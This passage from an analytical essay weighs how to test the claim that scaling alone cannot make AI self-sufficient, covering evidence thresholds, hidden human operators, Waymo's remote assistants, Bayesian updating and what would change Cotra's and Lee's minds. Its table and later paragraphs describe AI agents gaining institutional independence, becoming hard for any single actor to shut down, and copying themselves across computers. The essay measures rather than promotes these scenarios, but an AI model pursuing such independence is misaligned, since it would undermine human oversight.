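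| Hardware | An AI designs a chip or robot that people manufacture | Robots run a chip factory alone but import its machines and chemicals | Machines make processors, robots and their own tools from raw materials | Assembling robots from bought kits; salvaging old processors; growth that uses up a stock of imported parts | One year for moderate evidence; seven for decisive |
| Institutional independence | An agent rents servers with its own earnings | A company with no human members holds assets and signs contracts | Courts protect its assets from a former sponsor, and it keeps operating | A wallet whose developer also has the key; a company that a human member can close; an agent using someone else's identity | Two years, including a serious attempt to withdraw permission |

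The durations are judgements, and someone could reasonably choose others. A year covers every season and much routine maintenance. Seven years is long enough for many moving parts, such as fans and disks, to wear out. Most processors would still work, so testers would have to remove some to check that the machines could make more. Even a seven-year test can't prove that an industry would last "indefinitely", as Cotra's definition requires. But if the machines had made most of their own replacements by then, a sceptic would have to name something specific that was still likely to run out.

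Decisive evidence for energy and for hardware would probably arrive at about the same time. A power station needs electronics and a chip factory needs power, so machines that could make every part for one would be close to supplying the other. Moderate evidence for the two could arrive years apart.

Institutional independence is different because people can grant or refuse it at any level of capability. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computing. A newer model might pass them, but the cloud company could still close its account. Qu and colleagues set a higher standard for a self-sovereign agent: it must support itself financially "without a fixed human sponsor" and be hard for any single actor to shut down. If an agent met this standard only because legislators had passed a new law for AI,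 that would not count against the insufficiency claim, because the law would be a reorganisation separate from scaling.

Many impressive results don't even reach the first column for energy or hardware. Agents that copy themselves onto computers haven't replaced any of the people who maintain those computers, and the OpenLife agent that sold a book hadn't either.

### Workers out of sight

A trial is weak evidence if people are secretly helping. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a year of research inside a robotics laboratory and visits to technology conferences. At one conference, a speaker asked a humanoid robot for a hug and got one, but an operator out of the audience's view was controlling the robot's every movement with a virtual-reality headset. At a robot race, the camera showed only a humanoid, while two engineers steered it and two others supported a frame in case it fell.

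Video also can't settle whether a robot is working on its own, because a remote operator doesn't appear on screen. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) reports that humanoid robots sorted packages on a livestream for several days in May. Many viewers suggested that people were secretly controlling the robots, and the chief executive of Figure, the manufacturer, responded.

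Chojecki calls hidden help "intervention leakage" and proposes complete logs, repeatable runs and random audits. Robot testers would also record how often a robot recovers from its own faults. If a robot nearly always succeeds but seldom recovers by itself, someone nearby is probably resetting it. The auditors of a self-sufficiency test should include people who expect the system to fail, and they should be free to cut the outside network connection without warning.

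Human help can be hard to measure even when it is disclosed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. The assistants answer questions when a car requests help, but they don't drive it, and the car can reject their advice. Seventy people on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of an assistant's shift on average.

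The removal test could still show that the cars depend heavily on their assistants, despite this apparent near-independence. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several self-driving companies design their cars to stop safely, typically at the roadside, if they can't reach an assistant in time. Waymo's cars each drive about 1,300 miles a week. If each car met a problem it couldn't solve alone every 1,000 miles on average, about three quarters of the fleet would be stuck within a week of losing the assistants, compared with only about 1 percent if the average were every 100,000 miles. All seven companies the senator's office asked refused to say how often their assistants step in.

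The cars also need people to clean and repair them, so remote assistance is only part of their dependence. But the amount of human work is a poor measure of how much a system needs it, because two minutes of help can be a convenience or the only thing that keeps the car moving.

Cotra expects the same uncertainty on a much larger scale. She thinks there will probably be a period in which robots do most of the work of producing AI, people do some tasks here and there, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by withdrawing a few randomly chosen groups of workers for a month at a time. If production always continued without them, human workers would look less essential, though a month wouldn't reveal the jobs that come up once in ten years.

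### How far should a result move anyone?

A good test has results that one view makes much more likely than the other. Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how much this matters. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in the insufficiency claim, and then robots run a power station for a year with nobody on site and none of the agreed exceptions involved. This is moderate evidence, since the parts and fuel still come from human-run companies. Say that it had a 5 percent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with any others. The new level of confidence is

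(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.14 ≈ 0.29

so one result takes this person from 80 percent to about 29 percent.

Compare this with a new model that sets a record on a programming test. Almost everyone expects such records, so say the chance is 90 percent if the claim is true and 95 percent if it is false:

(0.8 × 0.90) / (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.91 ≈ 0.79

Both sides predicted that models would keep setting records, so a new record is little evidence against the claim and hardly changes the person's confidence in it, however remarkable the model is.

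If no power station has run for a year without people by the deadline, confidence in the claim should rise, but only to 88 percent. The rise is small because even someone who rejects the claim gave such a run no more than an even chance of happening by then.

An announced success is much weaker evidence against the claim if it may have depended on hidden human labour. Suppose that when no real success occurs, there is still a 20 percent chance that a company announces one, because it has concealed human help or failed to notice it. The chance of an announcement is then 24 percent if the claim is true and 60 percent if it is false. An announcement would lower confidence in the claim from 80 percent to about 62 percent. If a thorough audit confirmed the success, confidence would fall to about 29 percent, a drop nearly three times as large.

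The formula doesn't determine which probabilities to use. A defender of the claim could avoid losing any confidence in it by deciding, after the event, that the event had been likely all along. This is another reason to write the probabilities down beforehand.

### Moving the goalposts

Both sides will be tempted to change their standards as AI improves. In January 2026, in a discussion of whether AGI had already arrived, Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something useful that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do. If an agent soon ran one at a profit, some sceptics would probably say that the real test was running a café, and some enthusiasts would say that AI could now support itself. Running a vending machine would be a poor test of self-sufficiency whether or not the agent succeeded, because somebody else makes the snacks and the machine.

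Standards sometimes need to change, such as when a trial turns out to have a loophole like a warehouse full of spare parts. The testers should then close the loophole for every later trial and say what result they would accept next time. Someone who raises the standard after each success, and never names a result that would be enough, is no longer making a claim that evidence could count against.

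### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

An interviewer asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see within two or three years if self-sufficient AI were ten years away. They gave similar answers about robots. Cotra would want to track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots made, and to know why today's hands are poor. The obstacle would be more serious if nobody knew how to build a great hand at any price than if someone could build one for $100 million, because costs tend to fall with experience.

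Cotra would also watch the software that controls robots. Google DeepMind had shown robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects this ability to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated completely, she would push back her forecast for the route that depends on robots. She would also conclude that progress was slow if automation didn't take over more of chip and power production, whether through humanoids or specialised machines.

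Lee would look at the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He doesn't require dexterous hands, because cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if engineers gave the world's machines bigger knobs. If the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even mediocre ones, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong and that self-sufficient AI might be possible relatively soon.

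The number of humanoid robots sold could be misleading, because many buyers so far have wanted them for research or publicity. Repair records would be more informative. In the laboratory that Just Tech describes, repairs often took several people between a few days and two weeks. A robot that worked for a week and then spent a week in the workshop would be available only half the time, and it might take more human labour than it saved. A better measure would be the hours of useful work a robot does for each hour that people spend on it.

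Cotra and Lee would disagree about a future in which robotics advanced quickly but few robots were humanoid. Lee would see this as confirmation that people were still essential, because companies would be buying specialised machines and hiring people to load and repair them. Cotra wouldn't mind what shape the robots were, as long as they kept taking over more of the work. Their disagreement could be resolved by tracking how many people were still needed. If that number kept falling quickly, Lee would have been wrong to treat the lack of humanoids as a sign that people were essential. If it levelled off in the millions, Cotra would have reason to revise her forecast.

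Even that might not change Cotra's mind completely, because all of these signs concern robots, and she also gives some weight to the possibility that superintelligent AI will design tiny self-copying machines. Robot sales and factory staffing would not reveal this in advance. A better sign would be AI systems designing new kinds of self-copying cells or machines that worked after only a few laboratory trials, since Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly a much more intelligent system could make such discoveries.
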